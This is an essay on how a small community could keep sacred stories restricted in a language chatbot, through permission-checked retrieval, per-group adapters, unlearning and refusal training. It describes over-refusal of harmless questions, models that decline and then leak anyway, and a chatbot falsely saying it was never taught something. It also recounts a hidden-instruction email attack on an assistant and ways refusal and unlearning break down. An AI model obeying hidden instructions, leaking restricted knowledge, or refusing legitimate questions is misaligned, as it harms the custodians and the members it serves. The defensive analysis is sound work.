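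Checking the permissions of the person who asks isn't always enough. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft, illustrate this in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* with an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email to propose the day of the month that matches a project's revenue in millions. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds in her mailbox that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob, who, unlike Alice, wasn't allowed to see it.

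Their remedy is to give the model a document only if everyone in the exchange may read it. If Joseph asked the chatbot to help him answer a museum curator, the system would have to search as though the curator were asking. In a group chat with thirty members and a visiting linguist, it would have to treat every question as though a stranger had asked it. The system can't apply the rule to people it doesn't know about, such as a cousin reading over someone's shoulder.

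A store suits a small community partly because a change of permission takes effect with the next question, which helps with seasonal stories. The Waikato tests suggested that search is the main technical difficulty, but with only a few dozen restricted stories, staff could write a title and keywords for each by hand.

### Who may use a shared model

A permission check can skip a document in a store, but fine-tuning spreads what a model learns from a document across weights that it also uses for everything else. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate one group's knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without damaging the model. A developer can train a shared model to decline some people's questions about a restricted story, but the story is still in the weights.

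Bhatt and colleagues therefore let a person use a model fine-tuned from a public base model only if that person is allowed to read every document used in the fine-tuning. As before, the largest permitted audience is the overlap of the documents' access groups. The rule works because fine-tuning can't expose a document that the user wasn't already allowed to read.

They base their claim that breaking the rule is dangerous on earlier studies in which researchers extracted training text from models and found that larger models and larger datasets led to more memorisation. They also argue that a model can reveal a document's content in other words. They report no new measurements of how often fine-tuned models leak, and the earlier studies don't show what would happen with a model tuned on thirty stories. But the rule applies however rare leaks are, so someone who could accept one leak in ten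 thousand questions may find it too strict, though Esther probably wouldn't.

The case against weaker protections applies well to stories. An output filter can catch something with a regular form, such as a phone number, but it can't detect when a sentence comes from a document that the user isn't allowed to read. Software that removes names from the training data would leave the plot intact. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model, but the river story might appear in the aunt's transcript, a schoolbook summary and three interviews. Protecting all five together requires more noise, which makes the model less useful.

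The rule is awkward when access depends on the time of year. Nobody may hear the heron story until it snows, so if the story is in the training data, nobody may use the model in July. The rule also depends on the labels being right. It would allow a model trained on the place-name list and the interview about white clay, because both are labelled open, although together they reveal where initiates gather.

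A community that follows the rule has to choose between a model for many people trained on few texts and a model for few people trained on many. Microsoft has put a version of the rule into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets organisations fine-tune models on their own documents. If the customer names the audience, the method uses every document that the whole audience may read. If not, it looks for a group of people who may all read the same set of documents, and tries to maximise the number of people multiplied by the number of documents. Finding the best answer can take impractically long, so the software tries each existing access list as a starting point.

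An invented community chooses its model's audience by multiplying the number of users by the number of texts the model could use, and taking the highest score. It has 300 members with logins, 40 of whom are initiates. Of its 1,000 texts, 800 are open to everyone, 150 are for members and 50 are for initiates. A model for all members scores 300 × 950 = 285,000, and a model for initiates scores 40 × 1,000 = 40,000. Then 200 learners from outside the community get logins. A model for all 500 people can use only the 800 open texts, but it has the highest score, 400,000, so the members lose 150 texts from their own model. The community would do better to name the audience itself.

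### Matching adapters to permissions

With separate adapters, users don't all have to be limited to the same texts. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins University built such a system, *AdapterSwap*. In their example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, and the finance officer's draws on payroll and supply costs.

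To set up the system, developers sort documents by who may read them and train one adapter on each category, or several if a category is large. They also train a small statistical model to match questions to adapters. When someone asks a question, the system ranks the adapters by how well they suit it, rules out any that person may not use, and adds the best remaining one to the base model.

The team used pages from 21 websites as stand-ins for access categories and tested four base models of about 7 billion weights. They gave the system the first half of a page and used perplexity to measure how well it predicted the rest. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, so lower is better. Depending on the base model, perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 when the system could use the adapter trained on that website, and between 15.2 and 68.0 when it could not.

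These results confirm that the software left out the right weights, but they don't rule out someone getting restricted text by other means. The protection comes mainly from the design, since an adapter that isn't loaded can't affect the answer. With every adapter available, the system ranked the right one first only 69% to 81% of the time. A wrong choice may spoil the answer, but it doesn't bypass the permissions. For example, an initiate who asks for the river story might get something from the recipe adapter instead.

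Fleshman and colleagues found that adapters trained on smaller sets of documents tended to predict those documents better, probably because they had more trainable weights per token. An adapter trained on one family's thirty stories might memorize them almost word for word. That could help it reproduce the stories faithfully, but it would also make the adapter file nearly as sensitive as the tapes.

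Many people belong to more than one access group, and Jayaraman and colleagues, mostly at Oracle Labs, compared three ways to serve them. Loading all of a person's adapters and averaging their effects worked badly, and performance collapsed beyond two groups. Merging the adapters beforehand held up better, but it also got worse as the number of groups grew. Training a new adapter for each combination of groups that somebody belongs to, using those groups' combined data, worked best.

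One set of short factual questions covered ten topics. For a person with access to two of them, a Llama model's rate of exactly correct answers differed by 59 percentage points between the right combined adapter and a wrong one, compared with 20 points with averaging and 18 with merging. For people with access to one group, tests could almost always identify the active adapter, even on the smallest collection. That collection had 360 training questions across three subjects, which is the closest to the amount of material a family might have. However, the questions were in English, and the team trained each model only once per setting.

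The number of combined adapters grows quickly when groups overlap. The river story needs only three, for strangers, uninitiated members and initiates, because each group may hear everything the previous group may hear. A community with four clans, separate men's and women's knowledge, and both initiated and uninitiated members has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of member. Adding one adapter for strangers makes 17, and an open greeting has to go into the training data for all of them. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps and have trouble with more than a handful of groups.

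*AC-LoRA* (Lazier and colleagues, 2025) stores each adapter with the embeddings of the documents it was trained on. It compares a question with those embeddings, picks the relevant adapters that the person is allowed to use, and combines their responses, weighted by how closely each one matches the question. Choosing and weighting the adapters needs no extra training, so a family could add an adapter without anyone retraining the rest. In tests on two datasets, *AC-LoRA* matched or beat the best existing ways of mixing adapters. The embeddings would need the same protection as those in a document store.

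All these systems depend on knowing who is asking. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) ties adapters to secret keys that users include with their questions. According to the paper, this does not protect against a stolen key, and the remedy is to issue new keys.

Running the chatbot offline would also be difficult, because each phone would need its owner's adapters. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues that distributing such files securely becomes impractical as the number of access levels grows. With 17 kinds of listener, somebody would have to get 17 different packages to the right people and replace them whenever a girl was initiated or a man left the community.

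The four main systems here were designed for companies and similar organisations, where one owner holds all the documents and an administrator sets the permissions. If two departments disagree, a manager can decide. Esther's family, by contrast, doesn't hold its stories by the council's permission. An administrator who could load every adapter could hear the men's songs, the women's songs and everything the initiates know, and perhaps no one in the community is allowed all three. A family could instead train its own adapter, keep it on a drive at home and connect it when it chose. It would need a relative who could do this, and it would have to trust whoever ran the computer while the adapter was loaded.

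### The river story under two rulings

The choice between the custodians' members-only ruling and Esther's stricter proposal affects more than the river story if the programme has only one model.

| Where the story is | Ruling: members only | Ruling: initiates only |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | The chatbot tells nobody | The chatbot tells nobody |
| Document store | Every member can get the story | Only initiates can get the story |
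| Separate adapter | Every member can use that adapter | Only initiates can use that adapter |
| Shared model | Strangers lose the whole chatbot | Strangers and uninitiated members lose the whole chatbot |

In the shared model, Esther's ruling would stop an uninitiated member from asking how to say "good morning". That would pressure her to give way for reasons unrelated to the story. With a store or separate adapters, her ruling restricts only that story and leaves the rest of the chatbot available.

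Suppose Joseph's family and Esther's family each record their own telling. Joseph's family opens its telling to all members, while Esther's family keeps its telling for initiates. If each family has its own adapter, an uninitiated member can hear Joseph's family's telling and an initiate can hear both. Neither family has to persuade the other, and no vote is needed.

A shared model trained on both tellings can't respect both decisions. If members may use it, one of them could ask for the story and get Joseph's beginning with Esther's ending. If only initiates may use it, the members Joseph's family wanted to reach can't get his version from it.

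Initiates may hear both versions, but the chatbot shouldn't merge or average the two adapters for them. Doing so could produce a story that neither family tells, though it would help if the families held different facts about the same subject. The chatbot should load one adapter at a time and say whose version it is giving.

This arrangement works because the families have two recordings. Daniel's tape is a single recording, and if both families claim it, separate adapters won't settle the argument, because a member who hears it through the adapter of Joseph's family has heard what Esther's family wanted closed. Someone would still have to decide who has authority over the tape.

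### Taking the story back

Suppose the custodians close the river story to everyone in 2028. If it is only in a document store, a steward can remove it the same day. The steward has to delete the transcript, every chunk that includes part of it, their embeddings, and any saved conversations in which the chatbot told the story. The steward also has to deal with backups, because restoring an older one after a crash would bring the story back.

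If the story is in an adapter, the programme can delete the whole file, which immediately removes the story and everything else the adapter learned. It can then train a replacement without the transcript. Fleshman and colleagues tested this and found that perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. Retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the computing needed to fine-tune on the entire collection.

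That saving shrinks if the community uses combined adapters. A members-only story would be in 16 of the 17 adapters, so withdrawing it would mean retraining all 16, while withdrawing a story for the initiated women of one clan would mean retraining only one. The most widely shared material would therefore take the most work to withdraw, though it is also the least likely to need withdrawing.

Retraining has to start from a base model or adapter that was not trained on the story. If a developer continues training the old adapter on everything except the transcript, the story may remain. The story may also pass into another adapter if the programme trained it on summaries or school exercises written by the chatbot. Someone has to keep a list of such by-products, or the story could remain in a file with a different name.

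Retraining should take little computing for a small community. Fleshman's team trained each adapter on an average of more than 50 million tokens. The whole Hula collection has about 100,000 words, which is less than a hundredth of that even at four tokens a word. People who can judge the language are scarcer than computing power, and they would have to check the model again because retraining may change its answers to other questions.

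Companies with very large models have more reason to avoid retraining, and machine unlearning is an attempt to do so. The developer adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. One common approach looks for weights θ that make this quantity small:

L_keep(θ) − λL_forget(θ)

Here L_keep is the model's error in predicting the text it should retain, L_forget is its error on the text it should lose, and λ sets the balance between them. The training raises the error on the river story while trying to keep the error on everything else low. A developer needs the text of the story to do this, so someone who is allowed to read it must handle it again.

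Unlearned material often comes back when a model is compressed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compressed unlearned models by storing each weight in four bits, a standard way to fit a model on a small computer. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after. Their explanation is that unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding put many of them back where they had been. A community that compressed its chatbot to run on members' phones could undo the unlearning by accident.

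Further training can also restore unlearned knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on small amounts of loosely related text. General information about the Harry Potter series was enough to make one model reproduce passages from the books again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. If a language programme made its model unlearn the river story and then trained it on ten other stories about the same river, it might unintentionally restore the first story.

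These experiments changed the weights, which ordinary users of a chatbot on the community's own server can't do. Unlearning might therefore be a stopgap for a few days while the programme trains a replacement, but it gives the custodians little assurance that the story is gone from the model. Chen and colleagues, whose revised survey covers research up to May 2026, still list verifiable forgetting as a direction for future work.

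### Copies and base models beyond the community's reach

None of these methods works on a copy that somebody else holds. If the programme posts a model or an adapter for public download, people can copy it, compress it, merge it into other models and post the results under new names. The programme can take down its own page, and a licence like Te Hiku Media's may give it grounds to object to some uses, but it can't find every copy. A council that reversed its policy as San Ramón's did could switch off a server, but not the models on other people's computers. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* points out that controlling access with separate adapters also undermines the purpose of an open release, because the developer has to withhold some of the weights. A community could still publish an adapter trained only on open texts, if it was content for those texts to stay open permanently.

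A community also can't withdraw what the base model has learned. Companies have trained such models on huge collections of web pages and books, and some of those books may contain ceremonies or stories that an ethnographer published against a community's wishes. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. The largest models they tested had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. An obscure ethnography probably hasn't been memorised either, but a model that can't recite a ceremony may still reveal who performs it and what happens.

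Bhatt and colleagues treat the base model as public, so their rule doesn't cover restricted knowledge it already contains. That makes more sense for a company, whose secrets are mostly in its own files, than for Acoma, which objects to material that has been in print since 1942. The definition of correct access control in *Permissioned LLMs* has a similar gap. It counts an answer as permitted if the system used only the base model and the adapters open to the person asking, so a secret that came from the base model would be permitted too.

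A community can at least choose its base model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models, so someone could download it and search for a place name or a phrase from a song. It matters that the search runs on the community's own computer, because typing the phrase into a company's search page or chatbot would reveal it to the company. If custodians find restricted material, they can pick another base model or try to unlearn the material in their own copy, though unlearning has the weaknesses already described. Neither option would change anyone else's copy of the base model.

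Changing base models also means retraining every adapter, since an adapter fits only the model it was trained with. Retraining requires the original recordings and transcripts, so the programme should keep them in closed storage, with their labels, after training. Someone should check the labels again before retraining.

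## How a model learns to decline, and where refusal fails

A locked document store stops the chatbot from telling the river story to strangers, but they will still ask for it, and the chatbot has to give some reply. If the programme has trained a shared model on the story, the only remaining protection is for the model to refuse to tell it.

### How developers train refusal

Developers usually start with examples that pair a question with a refusal, such as "How did the river leave its bed?" and "That story is for members of the community." The training software measures the probability the model gave to each token of the refusal, then adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability.

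A model trained only on refusals will start refusing everything, so its training examples must also include similar questions that it should answer, such as "Where does the river flood in spring?" Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced such pairs by having a language model replace the dangerous words in a request with labelled blanks, translate the rest, and fill the blanks with either harmful or harmless words. This gave them over a million questions in 44 languages.

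Preference training comes next. The developer takes one question and two replies, and trains the model to favour one reply over the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation, tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ( β log [p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x)] − β log [p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x)] )

Here x is the question, y₁ the preferred reply and y₂ the rejected one. The probability of a reply is p under the model in training and p₀ under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start p equals p₀, so the quantity is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal while halving that of the story, the quantity falls to 0.63.

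Neuwinger and colleagues measured four chat models before training and after each stage, using questions they had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: before → after examples → after preferences | Harmless questions refused: before → after examples → after preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% |
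| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |

In Llama, Olmo and the older Apertus, most of the improvement on harmful requests came from the examples, which also made the models refuse more harmless questions. Preference training reversed much of that increase, except in Olmo. Apertus 1.5 initially answered few harmful requests but refused many harmless ones, and each stage reduced those refusals. The true over-refusal rates may be lower, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 84% to 68.5%. The models improved almost as much in languages that the training had left out, which is encouraging for a small community.

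A language programme could copy the two stages but not how the examples were made. A language model wrote, translated and checked the examples, and few models could do that in Hula. The list of questions to refuse would also be as sensitive as the custodians' list of facts to protect, so the programme couldn't send it to a company's model.

Preference training can expose the model to a story it is meant to withhold. The obvious rejected reply to "How did the river leave its bed?" is the river story, so a developer who follows the usual method will include that story in the training data. The developer could use an invented story as the rejected reply instead, which might also discourage the model from making up stories.

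Developers can also write rules into the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This takes minutes and suits seasonal stories, since someone can add a line about the heron story at the thaw and delete it at the first snow. But models follow such rules unevenly. Sun and colleagues tested two models using invented hospital roles. Without rules, the models leaked restricted information in about 97% of answers. With the rules in their instructions, one still leaked it in 9% and the other in 42%.

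### Refusal that depends on who is asking

The members-only ruling requires the chatbot to give different people different replies to the same question. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with a secret key of ten random tokens. In preference training, the preferred reply to a question about restricted knowledge was a full answer if the key came before the question and a refusal if it didn't. Questions about anything else got an answer with or without the key.

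They first restricted all medical knowledge, and the models scored between 99.75 and 100 on F1. This measure combines precision (here, how many of the answers the model gave were allowed) with recall (how many of the allowed answers it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a second test, three models learned about 200 invented authors, 20 of them restricted. The models scored 97 to 99, but a model that answered everything would have scored 95, because about nine in ten test questions called for an answer. The published precision and recall imply that the three models answered about 17%, 1% and 11% of the restricted questions without being given the key. This test is the better guide for a community, because its restricted stories probably resemble its open ones more than medicine resembles everything else.

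The team also tried wrong keys of three lengths and reports that the models refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks in the second test, unless a wrong key makes a model more cautious than having no key does. The key doesn't identify the person using it, so if one initiate passes it to a cousin, the programme has to retrain the model with a new key. SudoLM has only two levels of access, too few to separate strangers, members and initiates.

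Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave models written permissions instead of a key. They took 233 databases and invented four roles for each, from someone who could read everything to someone who could read very little. A model had to turn a question into a database query if the person's role allowed it, and otherwise reply "Access Denied". The team compared three designs:

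- one model that read the rules and decided for itself
- one model that wrote the query and a second that checked it against the rules
- one model fine-tuned, with a LoRA adapter, on examples of permitted and denied questions

They scored the refusals with F1, so precision is the share of refusals that were correct. On the simpler set of databases, adding a checker raised the F1 score of Mistral, a 7-billion-weight model, from 0.60 to 0.87. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.93, but on a second set with longer rules, the fine-tuned model scored only 0.66, while the design with the checker scored 0.82.

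Every design worked less well with longer rules. From the shortest rules to the longest, the leak rate rose from 5.5% to 33% with a checker and from 8% to 40% with the fine-tuned model. A community's protocols could easily grow long once they cover clans, seasons, men's and women's songs and recent deaths. The programme could use ordinary software to look up the one rule that applies to a question and show the model only that rule.

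Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query. A chatbot could likewise decline to tell a story and then summarise it. The team tested only clear rules that never conflict, and acknowledges that real rules are often incomplete or ambiguous.

Two methods from 2026 work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from January, needs no training. The developer runs sample questions under each permission and averages the activations at certain layers to get an "anchor" for that permission. When someone asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that person's permission. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software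 shifts the activations h:

h′ = h + α(c − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h)

The first added term pulls them toward c, the anchor for the person's own permission. The second pushes them away from each cⱼ, the anchor for a permission the person lacks. The default strengths are α = 0.6 for the pull and β = 0.02 for the push, so the pull is weighted 30 times as heavily.

The test used 11,000 questions about a fictional company with five departments. The violation score was 0.005 to 0.009, depending on the model, compared with 0.018 to 0.033 when the rules were only in the instructions. When testers tried to get past the controls, they succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% with instructions alone. But the violation score counts restricted terms in the answers, so a model that retold the river story without its names could still get a low score.

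Sun and colleagues' Permit, from May, learns its adjustments from examples. It finds a small set of directions in which activations change when the permission changes, and adjusts them only along those directions. In the hospital test, this reduced leaks from 9% to zero in one model and from 42% to 2.5% in the other. Answers to permitted questions stayed about as accurate in the first model and became much more accurate in the second. Under deliberate attempts to extract information, the first model leaked 1% of the time, compared with 14% when it was given written rules.

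Permit adds very few weights, but its test used about 3,000 questions and answers for each permission level. At that rate, a community with 17 kinds of listener would need about 51,000, and the whole Hula collection has only about 12,000 sentence pairs. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using Permit to strengthen ordinary access control, not to replace it. The locked store should therefore come first, with any of these methods as a second barrier.

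### What further training does to refusal

If the programme trains its chatbot to refuse and later fine-tunes it on new grammar lessons, the refusals may weaken even though the lessons contain nothing restricted. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

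Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After adapter training on 1,600 general instructions and answers, it answered between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset and the random starting point. After training that changed all its weights, it answered between 54% and 84%. Training on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact in all but one model. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same maths problems substantially damaged refusal in two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer shouldn't assume that any kind of training data is safe.

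Cao and colleagues could still tell from the activations of all 138 versions whether a request was harmful. The training had weakened the connection between that information and refusal. A repair may therefore only need to restore the connection, which should be easier than teaching the model to recognize harmful requests again.

Teaching a model a new language carries the same risk. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on new or synthetic languages weakened safety behaviour even though the data were harmless. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to small languages, merges the adapted model with another to preserve such behaviour, but describes merging as unlikely to be enough. A community is probably safest teaching the language first and refusal last, then repeating the refusal examples after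 every later round of training.

### Refusal in languages with little data

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in those with the least. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found wider gaps in four models, which refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests in English but 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate dropped from 100% to 7%.

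Somali has millions of speakers, as do Swahili and Yoruba, which are in Aziz and colleagues' lowest group. A model might do worse still in a language with thirty speakers. But some newer models have nearly closed the gap, at least for ordinary harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS 20B answered fewer than 1% of translated harmful requests across dozens of languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgements, also found only a slight lag behind English, though the size of the lag varied with the type of harm.

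A model can also have a low leak rate because it couldn't process the question properly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 harmless answers that small models gave to harmful requests in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40% were real refusals. In just over half, the model switched to another language or failed to produce a usable answer. If a community's chatbot doesn't leak secrets for that reason, moving it to a base model that handles the language better could remove the protection.

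These studies used requests that companies already train their models to refuse, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. No company has trained a base model to share Esther's part of the river story only with initiates, and nobody seems to have published refusal rates for that kind of knowledge.

### When the model can't tell who is an initiate

All four access methods require knowing the person's permission before the model replies. Anyone can type "I am an initiate", so the chatbot shouldn't treat the sentence as proof. Typing it might even make the model more likely to refuse an honest initiate. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless questions more often when the wording invoked legal authority.

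Someone who knows the initiates could set up their accounts in person. But the server would then hold a list of initiates, and some societies don't disclose who belongs. Initiates probably have the least need for the chatbot, because they know one another and can ask. They would lose little if their knowledge were kept out of the system, unless so few are left that nobody remembers all of it.

### What a refusal reveals

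A refusal can confirm that there is something to hide. Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 10% chance that initiates gather at Otter Bend, the place with the white clay. The chatbot refuses 95% of questions about real gathering places, and 5% of questions about places where nothing happens. The stranger asks about Otter Bend and gets a refusal. The chance that the guess is right is now

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

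One refusal has raised the probability that the gathering place is real from 10% to 68%. It would have stayed at 10% if the chatbot had refused questions about real and imagined gathering places equally often. The programme could achieve this by having the chatbot give the same reply to every question about where ceremonies take place, but that would also withhold open information, such as the location of the summer feast that everybody may attend.

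### Invented sacred stories

There seems to be no published case of a community's chatbot inventing a sacred story, but the Waikato models' false answers about Māori tribes came close. Good grammar makes an invented answer more convincing, and *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) warns against assuming that a model fluent in Igbo is faithful to Igbo culture. Researchers have begun to test what models know about myths, but *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which covers 18 models and ten cultures, leaves out Native American, Polynesian, Australian and Arctic Indigenous traditions.

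False sacred stories are unusually hard to correct. If the chatbot invents a recipe, any cook can post the right one. If it invents an ending for the river story, Esther can say it is wrong, but she can't say why without disclosing the part she wants to protect. If she corrects only some inventions, people may conclude that the others are true. She would do better to announce once that nothing the chatbot produces about initiation has any authority, and not comment on particular versions.

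The programme can also train the chatbot not to invent stories, by pairing questions about stories that nobody ever told with the reply that it has no such story. These examples would also make the chatbot's real refusals less conspicuous.

### When the base model refuses too much

Base models retain habits from their makers' safety training. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* describes earlier work that traced many refusals of harmless questions to words that are common in harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B, one of the best models at refusing harmful requests, also refused 32% to 45% of harmless questions that were worded similarly.

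In many communities, people ordinarily talk about killing and gutting animals, washing the dead, and childbirth. Anton Treuer gave rabbit snares as an example of what Ojibwe people openly share, but a chatbot might decline to explain them because the question contains the words for "snare" and "kill". A company's caution, rather than an elder's ruling, would then keep a girl from learning how her grandmother prepared a seal. The programme can counter this by including examples that fully answer questions about hunting, mourning and the body.

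Conversely, a model may break a taboo it can describe correctly. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected over 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. They asked models about some taboos directly, such as whether one may give a Chinese man a green hat, and hid the same taboos in everyday requests. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the direct questions correctly but gave an offensive answer to 87% of the hidden ones. Training a model on the taboos improved its behaviour but also made it identify taboos where there were none. They reduced this effect by adding questions and answers based on a survey of people's values.

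Some of the taboos came from travel blogs, and the team groups them mainly by nation, so the list is a poor guide to what any one clan forbids. The gap between explaining a taboo and observing it still matters for communities that avoid the names of people who have recently died. A chatbot might explain the custom accurately and then use a dead woman's name in the next answer. Ordinary software that checks each reply against a list of names would be more reliable, if the families agree to keep such a list.

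### Four replies to one question

An uninitiated fifteen-year-old from the community and a stranger each ask the chatbot, "What happens at Otter Bend?" The programme is considering four replies.

| Reply | What it gives away | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't talk about that." | Something at Otter Bend is restricted | A member has nowhere to go next |
| "I was not taught this." | Very little, if the chatbot uses it for ordinary gaps too | It is false if the model was trained on the answer |
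| "Ask Esther about that." | Something is restricted, and Esther knows about it | Strangers may pester Esther |
| People fish there, and it has white clay. | Nothing about the gathering, but it repeats the clue of the clay | A member may never learn that there is more to ask |

The second reply is honest only if the programme has kept the knowledge out of the model. If the answer is in the weights, the chatbot would be deceiving the community's children, and a child who found out might later doubt the chatbot whenever it said it didn't know a word. If the answer is in a locked store, "I have nothing on that for you" would be true, but the words "for you" give away almost as much as a flat refusal. The programme would also have to train the model to use the sentence consistently, because base models tend to explain their refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global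 Languages* found that refusals in most languages generally came with reasons or alternatives. If the chatbot explained that Otter Bend is for initiates, it would reveal everything except the ceremony itself.

Sending the girl to Esther is closest to what a relative might do, and to what Walter wanted for the heron story. It lets Esther see who has come and decide how much to say. For strangers, the chatbot could refer every question about a place to the language programme's office, whether or not anything is secret there. Someone would have to keep the referrals up to date, because a chatbot that kept recommending Esther after her death could distress her family and break the community's rule about names.

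The fourth reply works best on a stranger, who has no right to know that anything is missing. If the girl gets this reply, the gathering could end with the current initiates. The reply also has to leave out the clay, because an open interview already connects white clay with initiation.

The custodians must therefore also rule on who may know that the restricted knowledge exists. They may disagree on this even if they agree on the first ruling. Suppose Esther and Joseph both say that only initiates may know what happens at Otter Bend, but Esther wants silence, and Joseph wants young members to know whom to ask. If members log in, the chatbot can give strangers the fourth reply without the clay, which satisfies both custodians, but they still disagree about what it should tell the girl. The chatbot could start with silence and switch to referrals if Joseph persuades the others, whereas it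 couldn't take back a referral. But each year of silence leaves more fifteen-year-olds unaware that there is anything to ask about. The record for each item must include this ruling, or whoever writes the training examples will choose the reply.

### Refusing to build the model

So far "refusal" has meant a sentence that a chatbot produces, but the anthropologist Audra Simpson, who is Mohawk, uses the word for something people do. In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), Simpson describes how Mohawks of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, refuse to act as though Canada or the United States had the authority to say who they are. For example, they travel on passports of the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy the Mohawk belong to. Simpson also refuses as a writer by leaving out things that could harm the community's claim to govern itself.

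An earlier essay, *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), recounts an interview about membership in which a man kept saying that no one seemed to know. Simpson understood that he did know, and that he knew Simpson knew. Both of them understood his answer as a limit, and Simpson respected it, so it wasn't a deception. A chatbot's "I was not taught this" resembles his answer, but the girl at her keyboard has no such understanding with the chatbot and could take it literally.

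*R-Words: Refusing Research* (2014), by Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, argues that there is knowledge the academy doesn't deserve, and that research may not be what a community needs. The paper is about universities that collect stories of pain from poor and Indigenous communities, but both arguments extend to a company or language programme that wants to train a model. Under the first, a people can withhold its stories without proving that a leak would cause harm. Under the second, a developer has to show that the community needs a chatbot rather than a teacher's salary or a van to bring children to their grandparents.

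On this view, the best refusal is not to build the model, and refusal training can't replace that. A custodian who turns someone away still has to live with them and can reconsider when they come back, whereas a chatbot repeats a decision that somebody else made earlier. Carlson and Worrell (2026), in *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'*, report that many of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in their study were willing to refuse AI. They argue that Elders' authority comes from their relationships and responsibilities, which a machine can't have. The Guarani Mbya leaders who ended work on a translator were refusing in this sense, and so was the San Ramón administration that outlawed writing Keiwa. But the San Ramón decision also overrode members who had spent years on the dictionary, so a community's refusal, like any other ruling, can raise the question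 of who had the right to make it.

People who see their language dying have a strong argument against refusing new tools. At San Pedro, which has no fluent speakers left at home, refusal could mean that a learner never hears a reply in Keiwa. One of Carlson and Worrell's participants said, "My biggest concern is that we get left behind." That participant wanted Indigenous people involved in designing AI, because otherwise it would reproduce existing inequalities.

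Refusing to build a chatbot also doesn't stop others from building one. A teenager whose community has no chatbot can use a company's, which may have learned the language from missionary translations and may invent the rest. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) cites Peter-Lucas Jones, the head of Te Hiku Media, on Indigenous communities' need to control their own digital data. For people who share that view, a modest tool under the community's control is a better defence than none.

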